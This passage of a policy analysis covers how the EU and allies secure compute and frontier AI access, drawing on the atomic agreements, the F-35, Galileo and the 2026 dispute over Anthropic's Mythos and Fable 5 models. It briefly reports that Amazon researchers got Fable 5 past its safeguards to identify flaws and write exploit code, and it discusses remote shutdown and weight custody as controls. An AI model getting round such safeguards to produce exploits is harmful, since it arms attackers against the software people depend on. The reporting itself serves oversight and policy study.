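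Even the smallest gigafactory could train a model that the EU's AI Act would presume to pose systemic risk. The presumption applies to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak. If training achieves 40% of that, 25,000 chips perform 10¹⁹ operations a second and reach the threshold in about twelve days. Dispersing compute therefore gives inspectors more sites to watch, and each site could still train such a model.

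The effect of the EU's choice of sites on model theft depends on where developers keep their models. Seven gigafactories that serve different companies need not hold copies of the same weights. If a company keeps its model at one gigafactory, thieves have only one site to target. If it runs the model at all seven, the 2% yearly risk per site assumed earlier implies a 13% chance of at least one theft in a year. But a popular commercial model would probably run in many data centres anyway, so the EU's choice of sites would account for only part of that risk.

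Splitting compute among smaller sites also makes strong protection more expensive. If a security team able to resist a foreign intelligence service cost €50 million a year at a site of any size, protecting seven sites would cost €350 million a year. A consortium short of customers would be tempted to cut this spending, especially since most of the harm from a stolen model might fall on other countries. The tender sets common security conditions, but seven operators will have to implement them.

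### Competition between American states

Companies choosing data centre sites in the United States look for power, land and fast permits, and no tender requires them to build in a particular number of states. They can ask several states for better terms. States often offer tax relief, because chips and other equipment are so expensive that a sales tax exemption is worth a great deal.

Virginia's legislative auditors estimate that the state, which has the world's largest concentration of data centres, gave up more than $900 million in the 2023 financial year through its tax exemption. Good Jobs First, a group critical of company subsidies, counted at least ten states losing more than $100 million a year by 2025. Louisiana adopted an exemption in 2024, and Meta announced its campus there later that year. The timing suggests that the exemption helped, but Meta also needed a very large site and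 new power plants, which Louisiana could offer.

When states compete for a data centre, most of the winning state's gain can go to the company. Suppose a data centre is worth $60 million a year to one state and $50 million to another, and the company likes both sites equally. The first state has to offer slightly more than $50 million to be sure of winning, so it keeps less than $10 million. If a common rule limited both offers to $20 million, the winner would keep at least $30 million, and the company would choose on other grounds, such as electric power. The EU's limit on matching money works somewhat like this, but American states have no common limit.

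A data centre's local benefits can be small once construction ends. Virginia's auditors found that a typical one employed about 1,500 people at the height of construction but only about 50 full-time workers afterwards. Neighbours still live with the noise, and may pay more for electricity if the grid needs new lines. The tax revenue can be large, but a state exemption may reduce it, and it does not always go to the people affected.

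Local voters in the United States have begun to reject data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 ballot measures to restrict data centre construction, by CNBC's count. They sided against data centres in nearly all the measures, according to Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), and the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota. Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers* (2026) reports that opponents cited utility bills, water use and air pollution. Germany's economy minister, Katherina Reiche, pointed to the American elections when she warned against letting legitimate concerns turn into general opposition, according to Bayerische Staatszeitung. The newspaper also notes that many American localities have imposed moratoria.

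These votes do not show what Americans in general would decide, because measures tend to reach the ballot where opponents are already organised. The country has more than 3,000 counties and many thousands of towns, so a company that loses in one can try another, and refusals may move data centres more than they reduce the total. If enough places refused, though, companies would have to offer more to be accepted, perhaps by paying for their own power supply or compensating residents directly, as ITER's host compensated Japan. Companies might also concentrate more of their computing in the few places that accept very large sites.

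A local veto gives residents power over construction but hardly any over AI safety. A town can reject a data center because of its demand for water or electricity, but once the data center is running, the town has no right to inspect its models or stop a training run. A dangerous model may use no more electricity than a harmless one, so the objections that win local votes are a poor guide to which facilities need the closest oversight.

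## Who could use the results of earlier shared programmes

Governments that back a gigafactory will pay for computing time on machines that a private consortium owns and runs, so they will rely on a promise of future use. Partners in earlier programmes had similar promises, which were not always kept. Britain lost access to atomic research that its scientists had helped to start, and later to the secure parts of the Galileo satellite system. Turkey paid for F-35 fighters that the United States then refused to deliver.

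### Wartime atomic research

In August 1943 President Franklin Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, agreed to build an atomic bomb together. The *Quebec Agreement* (1943) explained that most of the expense had fallen on the United States because building large plants on both sides of the Atlantic would waste wartime resources. The Americans therefore had the plants and most of the engineers who knew how to run them. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian supervised the work.

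The agreement set different rules for sharing different kinds of knowledge. Committee members and their close advisers could exchange everything. Scientists could share all their results with colleagues on the same part of the project. For the design and operation of large plants, the committee would approve whatever exchange seemed necessary to finish the bomb quickly. Churchill let the American president decide what industrial use Britain could make of the work after the war. In return, Britain got a veto, since neither country could use the bomb against a third without the other's consent.

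A year later, at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, the two leaders went further and promised that their governments would continue full collaboration for military and commercial purposes after Japan's defeat until both agreed to end it. Roosevelt died in April 1945, and when the British raised the promise that June, American officials could not find their copy of the agreement.

Roosevelt's successor, Harry Truman, signed a new memorandum with the British and Canadian prime ministers in November 1945. It called for "full and effective cooperation" in atomic energy, and within five months the signatories were arguing over what that meant. Britain had announced that it would build reactors to make plutonium and wanted the American designs. In *Control of Atomic Weapons*, Truman recounts arguing by cable with the British prime minister, Clement Attlee. Attlee wrote that Britain had left the large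 plants to the Americans in the belief that they would share what they learned. Truman replied that nobody had told him the memorandum covered plant designs, and that he would not have signed it if they had.

The Quebec text better supports Truman's side of the argument, because it tied the sharing of plant designs to finishing the wartime bomb. His refusal is harder to reconcile with the Hyde Park promise, which expressly covered the years after the war.

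The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* (1946), which became law that August, barred any exchange with other nations on industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. It also stopped the new Atomic Energy Commission from supplying foreign governments with fissionable material, the fuel for reactors and bombs. Anyone who passed on secret data with reason to believe that it would help a foreign nation faced up to ten years in prison, and the penalty could be death if they meant to injure the United States. A later treaty, or a later agreement approved by Congress, could override these rules. The two wartime agreements could not, because they were secret deals made before the Act and Congress had approved neither.

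The British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, complained in 1947 that the Americans had not kept to what they had agreed at Quebec and Hyde Park. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*, the American ambassador, Douglas (1947), reported replying that American law now prohibited a full exchange. The legislature had since passed a law that prevented the executive from keeping its promise.

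The Act made no exception for Canada either, although the Canadians had been remarkably open. In a letter that Acheson (1946) passed to the White House in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman*, a Canadian diplomat wrote that the United States had full information about the Chalk River reactor project and kept an official there permanently. Attlee had urged the Canadian prime minister to support his reading of the memorandum, but the prime minister declined to take a strong position.

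The American side had serious security reasons. *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, a State Department history by Arneson, records a concern that plutonium reactors in Britain would be exposed in another war. American officials also feared that a new private arrangement would undermine talks at the United Nations on international control. While Congress was debating the bill, police arrested Alan Nunn May, a British physicist from the joint laboratory in Montreal, for spying. It later emerged that Klaus Fuchs, a member of the British team at Los Alamos, had given the Soviet Union details of the bomb. He did so while the wartime sharing was still in force, so the Act came too late to stop him. His case still shows that the worry about partners was reasonable.

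### Britain's own bomb and the agreement of 1958

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans needed. From July 1946 the two countries split newly available ore equally, and Britain's share piled up while the American programme ran short. American negotiators reopened talks in late 1947. Under the deal of January 1948, the United States got most of the ore and the Quebec Agreement lapsed, along with the British veto. In return, Britain got exchanges of information in nine areas, as far as American law allowed. Arneson acknowledged that the Americans shared less than Britain wanted, and gave the 1946 Act as the reason. American negotiators had no authority to give plant designs in exchange for the ore.

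By then Britain had decided to make its own bomb. A small group of ministers approved it in January 1947, and scientists tested it off Western Australia in October 1952. Under the Act, American officials could withhold files, but the British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos took home what they remembered, though their knowledge had gaps, especially in handling plutonium metal. In 1949 American officials offered Britain bombs made in the United States if it would cut back its own programme. The British government refused to depend on another country for such a weapon.

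Congress loosened the law in 1954, but a minister told Parliament two years later that the resulting agreement still excluded the design and manufacture of weapons (Hansard, 1956). Congress made the decisive change in 1958, after the Soviet Union had launched the first satellite and Britain had tested a hydrogen bomb. It allowed the exchange of weapons data with an ally that had made "substantial progress" in the field, and only Britain qualified (Lowry, 2018). The condition remains in American law (govinfo, *Title 42*).

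An ally therefore had to build nuclear weapons without American design data before it could receive any. The rule makes sense as a way to avoid creating new nuclear powers, since it helps only countries that already have nuclear weapons. But it also rewards an ally for developing them, which the original restriction was supposed to discourage.

The 1958 agreement covers nuclear information, submarine propulsion and the non-nuclear parts of weapons. It does not transfer complete weapons or control over them, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Amendment to the Agreement* from 2024, when the two governments removed the last expiry date. The ministry says the arrangement has cut British costs significantly and left the deterrent "operationally independent". *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, in the London Review of Books, describes a less equal relationship, in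 which Britain received detailed drawings of modern American hydrogen bombs but the United States gained substantial power over British nuclear policy. Both accounts can be right, because a country may be free to fire a weapon and still need another's help to maintain it for decades.

### The F-35 and its software

Eight countries joined the United States in developing the F-35, in tiers that depended on how much they paid. Britain, the only first-tier partner, paid about $2 billion. Italy and the Netherlands formed the second tier, and Turkey, Canada, Australia, Norway and Denmark each paid between $100 million and $200 million to join the third. A higher tier brought more influence over the design and more staff in the programme office, but not the software's source code, which a country needs to change how the aircraft works.

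In March 2006 Britain's procurement minister, Lord Drayson, told American senators that Britain could not buy the F-35 unless it could operate and upgrade the aircraft independently, which the British called operational sovereignty. President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Tony Blair announced in May that they had agreed on the principle, and Britain signed up for the next stage of the programme in December. The principle's practical meaning remained in dispute. The aviation writer Bill Sweetman, quoted in TWZ's *You Don't Need A Kill Switch To Hobble Exported F-35s*, says that Britain renewed a request for its own reprogramming laboratory in 2006 and that the United States finally refused in 2009.

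The laboratory matters because of the mission data files that crews load before a flight. These files contain models of enemy radars and help the aircraft identify threats and choose the route on which it is hardest to detect. A unit in the United States prepares and tests the files for eleven countries, including Britain. The countries pay the whole cost, but American policy does not allow them to run independent tests outside the continental United States. The security argument for this policy is that an enemy could learn a good deal from the files and code about how to find the aircraft, and every additional laboratory is another place to steal them from.

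Israel got better terms on the F-35 than any of the three levels of partner that had paid to develop it. According to TWZ, it is the only foreign operator that can fly the aircraft outside the American logistics network, install its own software and carry out major maintenance independently, though it still needs parts from abroad. A government's bargaining position when it bought the aircraft evidently affected its terms more than its share of the development costs did.

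Turkey had planned to buy 100 F-35s, and its firms made parts for every aircraft. It also ordered the S-400, a Russian air defence system. The American government warned that operating both could teach Russia how to detect the F-35. Turkey replied that it would keep the S-400 separate from NATO's networks, and proposed a joint technical group to examine the risk. When the first S-400 equipment arrived in July 2019, the United States removed Turkey from the programme with the support of other partners. Turkey's first F-35s were at an American base where its pilots were training, so the United States could simply keep them. It also withheld parts that Turkey had paid for and moved the Turkish firms' work elsewhere.

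Turkey continued developing its own stealth fighter, the Kaan, which first flew in 2024. The prototypes use American engines, so Turkey still depends partly on the United States. TWZ reported in March 2025 that Turkey was still negotiating a return to the F-35.

### The rumour of a kill switch

After the United States suspended military aid and intelligence for Ukraine in March 2025, newspapers in several European countries asked whether it could disable their F-35s remotely. The rumour that it could seems to have begun on social media, according to *There Is No Kill Switch*, published online by the aircraft's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The F-35 programme office said on 18 March that "there is no kill switch" (Breaking Defense, 2025). The Belgian chief of defence had already said he had no indication that one was possible, and the Swiss defence department had said that nobody could block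 its aircraft from outside.

All of these sources sell the aircraft or have bought it, so they have an interest in defending it. But nobody has produced evidence of a switch, and TWZ, which is quite critical of the programme, found none. The idea that the Americans could send a disabling command through the logistics network remains conjecture. TWZ notes that sending one would break the contracts and might endanger the rest of the fleet.

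The ordinary dependence is well documented. The manufacturers keep the technical data needed for many repairs, and operators have to send sealed electronic units to designated facilities. Parts are scarce even for the American air force. A country that lost support could keep some aircraft flying for a while by taking parts from the others, but those aircraft would have no new mission data and would be easier to shoot down. Justin Bronk of RUSI adds that a country that also relies on the United States for satellites, targeting and munitions would have bigger problems. Canada and Portugal both reconsidered buying the aircraft that month, and Gizmodo's *The Pentagon Denies the F-35 Has a Kill Switch* points out that neither mentioned a kill switch. The Canadian prime minister gave the geopolitical environment as a reason.

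### Galileo's encrypted signal

Galileo broadcasts open signals that any phone can use and an encrypted signal, the Public Regulated Service, that is harder to jam or imitate. The encrypted service is meant for armed forces, police and emergency services. A 2011 EU decision gives every member state, the Council, the Commission and the EU's diplomatic service unlimited and uninterrupted access to it. Each member state that uses the service chooses its own users and names a national authority to control their receivers and keys.

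A country outside the EU needs one agreement on protecting secret information and another on the terms of use. The second may allow its firms to make receivers, but not the security modules inside them that handle the encryption. Britain was a member when the EU adopted these rules. It had paid more than £1 billion towards Galileo, and a British company, Surrey Satellite Technology, had built the navigation payloads for most of the satellites.

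After Britain voted in 2016 to leave the EU, rules it had supported began to apply to it. In 2018, while Britain was still a member, its firms could no longer win new secure contracts because the work would continue after it left. The EU's negotiator, Michel Barnier, offered Britain an agreement on using the encrypted signal, but no part in designing or governing the secure system. The British government objected that it had helped pay for and build the service, and argued that its forces could not safely rely on a signal for their weapons without seeing how it worked.

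The EU argued that it had built Galileo to avoid depending on anyone else. A non-member that made the security modules could withhold them in a dispute, and one that knew the whole design would be harder to exclude later. The same rules applied to Norway and the United States, which had also asked for access. If the EU had made an exception for Britain, it would have found it hard to refuse one to others.

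In late 2018 Prime Minister Theresa May said that British forces would not use the encrypted service. Britain therefore turned down the lesser access it was offered, as well as losing the greater access it wanted. In May 2018 the government had begun studying a British satellite system projected to cost up to £5 billion. It dropped the plan in September 2020 to look at cheaper alternatives.

Galileo's security monitoring centre, which watches for threats to the system and manages access to the encrypted service, had its main site near Paris and a backup at Swanwick in southern England. In January 2018 the European Commission decided to move the backup to Spain. Hosting the backup gave Britain no leverage over the programme, because the other members could build a replacement before Britain left the EU.

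### The levers compared

The means of cutting off a partner differ mostly in how fast they work and in what they leave behind.

| Lever | Earlier case | Speed | What the partner kept | Equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the lead state | The 1946 Act | Months to pass, then 12 years in force | What its scientists knew | Export controls on models and chips |
| Custody of equipment, code or keys | Turkey's undelivered F-35s, Galileo's keys | Immediate | Nothing it had not already received | Holding the weights and running the model for others |
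| Updates and supplies | F-35 parts and mission data | Gradual | Aircraft that become less useful | New versions, security fixes and replacement chips |
| Membership rules | Britain and Galileo | Years of warning | The open signals and the right to negotiate | Conditions for belonging to a joint project |

The first of these applies to AI almost unchanged. American officials needed no partner's consent to revoke foreign access to Mythos in June 2026. A member that wants a dependable promise from the lead state should therefore ask that state's legislature to approve it. The 1946 Act recognised such approval as a way to override its restrictions. A later legislature could still change its mind, but only by breaking a public commitment.

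Custody works differently for AI, and much depends on whether the partner has a copy of the weights. If it only has structured access (use under set conditions, without the weights), the operator can end that access by closing an account. Remote shutdown was a rumour about the F-35, but it is an ordinary feature of a hosted AI service. The partner loses use of the model immediately, whereas it might keep an F-35 flying for a few months after support ended.

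A partner with a copy of the weights is in a stronger position than Turkey would have been with F-35s in its hangars, because weights do not wear out and the partner can copy them and share the copies. Suppose access to a model is worth €100 million a month to a member, and a copy without updates loses a tenth of its remaining value each month as newer models appear. A member that loses a hosted service gets nothing from the first day, while a member with a copy still gets about €718 million over the first year, or 60% of what it would have had. At the end of that year, the copy is still worth €28 million a month.

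A member with a copy of the model would still have that much value after being expelled, so the threat of expulsion would do little to make it keep to the project's safety conditions. If the members discovered a dangerous flaw, they could switch off a hosted model everywhere, but they could only ask the holder of a copy to stop using it.

Galileo's system of keys looks like a compromise, and engineers could copy it by encrypting a model's weights so that approved chips run them only with a current key. The protection would be weaker than Galileo's, because anyone who extracts the decrypted weights once has the whole model and no longer needs a key. Galileo's satellites constantly send new signals, so an expired key is of little use.

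Members that fear losing access therefore have good reason to ask for their own copies of the model, while those that worry about misuse or theft have good reason to want it kept in one place. A project could make hosted access more acceptable by limiting the grounds on which the operator can withdraw it. For example, it might allow the operator to suspend everyone at once in an emergency, but require a year's notice before excluding one member over a political or commercial dispute. Britain had more than three years between its referendum and its departure from the EU, which was enough time to study a replacement for Galileo and find out what it would cost.

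Such a rule still works only if the host obeys it, and the history of the atomic agreements gives members reason to keep some capability of their own. Excluding a member can also reduce the oversight available to those who remain. Britain built its bomb and Turkey its fighter outside the programmes that had excluded them. If an excluded member of an AI project did the same, the others would lose any right they had to inspect its work.

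## Who gets access to frontier AI models and chips

In the spring of 2026 the European Union wanted to use an AI model that it had not paid for or helped build. It had to negotiate with a private American company because, unlike Britain after the war, it had no earlier promise to appeal to. Before the two sides agreed on terms, the American government restricted the model.

### A restricted release

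On 7 April Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It had already found thousands of serious flaws unknown to the software's developers. One, a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, let an attacker crash any machine running that operating system, which is known for its security. Anthropic decided not to release the model to the public. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), the company gave access to eleven outside partners, all American, and to more than 40 other organisations, so that they could repair important software before attackers had a similar tool.

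European banks and governments used much of the same software. Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments demanded access to Mythos, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*. The European Commission held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but progress stalled. In early May the company declined to discuss Mythos with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice.

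OpenAI then offered the Commission access to a new model that could also find and exploit flaws. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the company's talks with the EU, made the offer in a letter in May. LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that the company had also begun contacting member states.

On 29 May Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco, and the company invited the Commission to arrange access to its Mythos model for ENISA, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. Four days later, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced access for about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries. ENISA still had to agree on how it would use the model securely. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source at ENISA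 saying the agency did not yet have confirmation.

### The American order of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Mythos 5 went to a few Glasswing partners. Anyone could use Fable 5, which had the same underlying model but stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Three days later the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either version anywhere in the world.

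Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They got it to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, in his letter to Anthropic, cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models.

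Anthropic considered the danger small. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The company had a commercial reason to play down the problem, but anyone with the Amazon report and access to those models could repeat the comparison. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases, but the filter also blocked harmless requests more often.

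The order relied on a new reading of export law. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The letter to Anthropic treated remote use of a model as an export. A Fable customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the order. If the new reading stands, export controls could apply to foreign users with structured access even though they never receive the weights.

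### Who lost access

The order was aimed at foreigners, but Anthropic could not immediately check its users' nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers, including Americans, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models kept running. Cisco and the security firm Dragos confirmed that they still had a preview version older than Mythos 5, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*. News reports disagreed about who had been cut off. Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that users outside the United States had lost access.

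Although ENISA had never had access, the same article lists it among those that lost it, and Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) likewise describes the EU as losing access. MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed on 1 July that Anthropic's invitation had not yet led to "effective access".

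The American government restored access in stages. On 26 June it let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions and their foreign employees, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). The same day, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both Anthropic models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 stayed limited to the approved American organisations while Anthropic discussed access for foreign partners with the government. Those partners no longer needed a licence, so export law alone does not explain the delay.

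| Date in 2026 | American organisations | General public | ENISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview, for selected organisations | No access | No access |
| 9 June | Mythos 5, for selected organisations | Fable 5 | An offer, with terms unsettled |
| 12 June | Mythos Preview, for at least some that already had it | No access | An offer, with terms unsettled |
| 26 June | Mythos 5, for more than 100 institutions | No access | An offer, with terms unsettled |
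| 1 July | Mythos 5, for approved organisations | Fable 5 | An offer, with terms unsettled |
| 10 September | Mythos 5, for approved organisations | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |

### ENISA's access and the newer versions

By 10 September ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and was testing it, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). It may use the model only for defence. According to an insider cited in Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*, neither ENISA nor Britain's AI Security Institute received the newer Mythos 5.1.

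News of ENISA's access came 104 days after the San Francisco meeting, and the export controls were in force for only 18 of those days. Most of the delay therefore came before or after the controls, while the two sides were still settling the terms. The American government may also have contributed to the later part of the delay, since Anthropic was still consulting it about foreign partners in July.

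On 6 October Anthropic introduced three levels of access for security professionals and moved existing Glasswing members to one of them. All three include Mythos 5.1 and later models, so ENISA should now qualify for newer versions. Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and invited cybersecurity organisations to apply for it. No one has publicly confirmed that ENISA has it. Britain's institute tested a version of 5.2 before its release, according to its December report *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

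### What a regulator can judge without access

In May Lucilla Sioli, the head of the EU's AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that her staff's analysis had found significant capabilities in Mythos. Her staff had worked without access to the model. A regulator without access can read the developer's test results, ask other testers what they found and examine flaws that the model has helped to repair. Anthropic also published cryptographic hashes, a kind of digital fingerprint, of its reports on flaws that nobody had yet fixed. Once Anthropic publishes a report, anyone can use its hash to check that the company had already written it in April.

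This evidence can show that a model is powerful, but not whether it could break into a particular country's tax system or power grid. It also gives little information about how often the safeguards fail. If a method of evading them works once in every 100 attempts, testers need about 300 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it work. A regulator without access has to trust that the developer made enough attempts with suitable methods.

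The June dispute depended on this kind of test. To judge whether Fable 5 was more dangerous than older models, an evaluator had to give them all the same tasks. European officials could test the older models throughout, but not Fable 5 while Anthropic had it switched off.

ENISA's access helps the EU defend its networks, but checking whether a developer has controlled its model's risks is a separate task. Tests of Mythos 5 may miss abilities or weaknesses that first appear in 5.1. Since 2 August, the Commission has been able to demand access to models for evaluations under the AI Act, although The Next Web claimed that the EU had no way to compel an American company to share one. A company could still face a European demand that conflicts with an American export order.

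### European plans for structured access

In July the European Commission responded with its *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons to limit access, but complains that they often do not explain how they choose who gets it.

The Commission and ENISA are to write a "European Blueprint" for access to models with advanced cyber skills by the end of 2026. It would set criteria and security conditions for each kind of user, such as public authorities and power companies. Developers would be asked to tell the EU early about planned access programmes, and the blueprint would also set out how the EU would respond if a developer or a foreign government withdrew access. The Record notes that the plan has no legal force. A developer could therefore follow the blueprint for some countries but not others.

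ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre are also due to open a secure platform by the end of 2026, where organisations could test models on simulated networks before using them to protect real ones. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs. The platform would so have been little use to ENISA in July, when it had no access to Mythos 5, but it could later help a hospital or electricity company learn from other users' tests.

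A European centre for evaluating models is to follow in 2027. Most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU, so the centre would fill a gap. Anthropic had the American government, Britain's institute and private testers test Fable 5's safeguards before release. A European team would need similar early access, but the plan does not oblige developers to give it.

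### Separate offers to members of a federation

OpenAI approached the Commission and national governments at the same time. Osborne said the aim was to help defend European institutions and utilities, and there is no evidence that the company meant to divide the Commission and the governments. But separate offers can weaken a federation's bargaining position even if the supplier doesn't intend that.

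Suppose the 27 EU governments want a supplier to let them test every new version of its model. If they all refuse separate deals until the supplier agrees, each gets a payoff of 4. A government that accepts a separate deal gets 3 if it is the only one to do so and 2 otherwise. A government that holds out gets nothing if any other accepts a separate deal, because the supplier then no longer needs a common agreement.

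Let q be the chance that all the other governments hold out. Holding out is then worth 4q, and a separate deal is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so holding out is better only if q is above two-thirds. If each of the other 26 governments independently has a 95% chance of holding out, q is only about 26%. For q to exceed two-thirds, each would need about a 98.5% chance. In reality, a supplier that signed with one small country would still want the rest of the European market, so the EU could withstand some defections. A separate deal with France or Germany would do more damage.

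Buying access jointly would reduce this problem, and the Action Plan says the Commission will explore it. Anthropic also made its offer to a common agency, which left less room for rivalry between governments. But The Next Web expected national cybersecurity agencies and banks to want direct access instead of relying on ENISA.

### The American chip tiers and Pax Silica

In January 2025, the American government's AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced chips, splitting EU members between the top two. Ten members, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain, were in the top tier and could buy chips with few limits. The other 17, including Poland, Portugal and Greece, were in the second tier. Each could import roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents in total through 2027, with exceptions for small orders and companies with special American approval.

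Under a similar limit today, a gigafactory in Portugal could open with 40,000 H100-equivalents but would need special approval to expand to 100,000. One in Germany could expand without that approval, so companies would have reason to choose Germany even if Portugal had cheaper power. Top-tier governments would also have less to gain from fighting the limit than second-tier ones.

The Commission objected to the rule when it came out. In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The rule had extended export controls to model weights, as Mayer Brown notes. The order against Anthropic went further by restricting the use of a model whose weights stayed with the developer.

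Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on the supplies AI needs, from minerals to chips. The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, took part in the first meeting in December 2025 as a separate country. The EU joined in June 2026, after French opposition. Joining as a bloc lets EU members without a company like ASML benefit from ASML's importance to the US. But the group deals with supply chains and gives members no right to use American models, and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, still had to wait until September for access to Mythos after the EU joined.

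### The case for a narrow release

Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws, which its users could either repair or exploit. Anthropic's partners could fix software while few attackers had a comparable tool, but each additional user made misuse or theft more likely. Semafor reported that American officials worried Mythos had already gone to partners too closely linked to China, and that they had a South Korean telecoms company in mind.

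If each organisation with access has a 0.1% chance a year of letting an attacker use the model, the chance of at least one such failure in a year is about 5% with 50 organisations and 18% with 200. With 100,000, it is practically certain. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will eventually need advanced cyber tools, so a short list of trusted users can only be a temporary measure. Fable 5 reached far more people, but its filters also block some of the defensive work that security teams want Mythos for.

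The argument supports a limit on how many organisations have access, but not a preference for those from a government's own country. In the example, adding ENISA to 200 existing users would raise the risk by less than a tenth of a percentage point. An allied security agency is not obviously more likely to lose control of the model than one of the American companies on the June list. The Commerce Department could enforce its conditions more easily on American companies, which is a reason for some preference, but ENISA could have accepted monitoring and limits on use.

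Exclusion from frontier models does more harm to a country that relies on software few others use. When a Glasswing partner fixes a flaw in Linux, the update protects any bank that installs it, whether European or American. But nobody outside Europe is likely to look for flaws in an Estonian government database or a German utility's control software, so their owners need a capable model of their own or help from someone who has one.

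In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within six to twelve months. ENISA's 104-day wait was more than half of the shorter period and over a quarter of the longer one. Chatham House argues that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes also leaves governments with less shared evidence for handling a cross-border crisis. There is a strong case for a short initial restriction because a leak could not be undone, but that case weakens as other companies catch up and attackers find other tools.

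### Negotiate, use or build

European governments could try to bargain for better access. They control entry to a large market, and a Commission spokesman warned in May that the EU would secure access to Mythos, if needed, once its enforcement powers began in August. The Next Web attributed a change in Anthropic's position to pressure from finance ministers, the European Central Bank and the Commission. But in June, Anthropic was willing to provide access and the US government was preventing it. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy favour making Europe indispensable to the supply chain, which could give it influence over Washington as well as over AI companies. ASML is the obvious example, but withholding its machines would eventually reduce Europe's own supply of chips.

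A second approach is to make better use of the models already available to Europeans. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were successfully fixing flaws with less sophisticated models. Anthropic says that the bottleneck is now checking, reporting and repairing flaws. If a bank's engineers can repair 100 flaws a month and existing tools already find 300, a model that finds 1,000 will not help much unless it also writes reliable repairs or picks out the most dangerous flaws. The EU also has to finish applying its main cybersecurity directive. LaCasse reports that in May only 21 of the 27 member states had passed the national laws to do so. Europe can make these improvements without foreign permission, but its defenders will still be at a disadvantage if attackers get models that defenders cannot use.

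The competition economist Cristina Caffarra objects to the dependence itself. She is a leading advocate of EuroStack, a campaign for European-made digital infrastructure. The campaign argues that European suppliers cannot grow while public bodies and companies buy mainly from American rivals. The June order supports her concern, because Anthropic's customers lost access to two models within hours, regardless of their contracts. BNP Paribas and the French AI developer Mistral had already begun work on an alternative to Mythos, and the Commission's plan calls for urgent, large-scale investment in European frontier AI.

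Building a competitor to Mythos would be expensive, and European developers would still need American chips. But even a European model a year behind Mythos could keep basic security work going if Washington cut off access again, and would make separate offers from American companies less tempting. Governments could pay for it while they negotiate over the newest models, much as Britain got access to American weapons data only after developing its own weapons. Such a model would be a poor substitute against an attacker using the latest system, so Europe would still have reason to seek access to the American ones.

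## Voting rules and shared control in proposed multinational AI projects

Governments that cannot afford a frontier model alone could build one together, but they would then have to agree on who may run it, release it or shut it down. Researchers have proposed several such projects since 2024. They differ most in whether the United States takes part. The country has most of the world's AI compute and the leading developers, but it could dominate any project it joined.

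### Five designs

The most detailed plan is *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought. Forethought calls the project "Intelsat for AGI", after the satellite consortium Intelsat. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand would found the project with four countries important to the chip supply (Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea). They would hire one or more existing companies to develop the models. Members would also agree not to use more than 10²⁷ operations to train any model without the project's approval.

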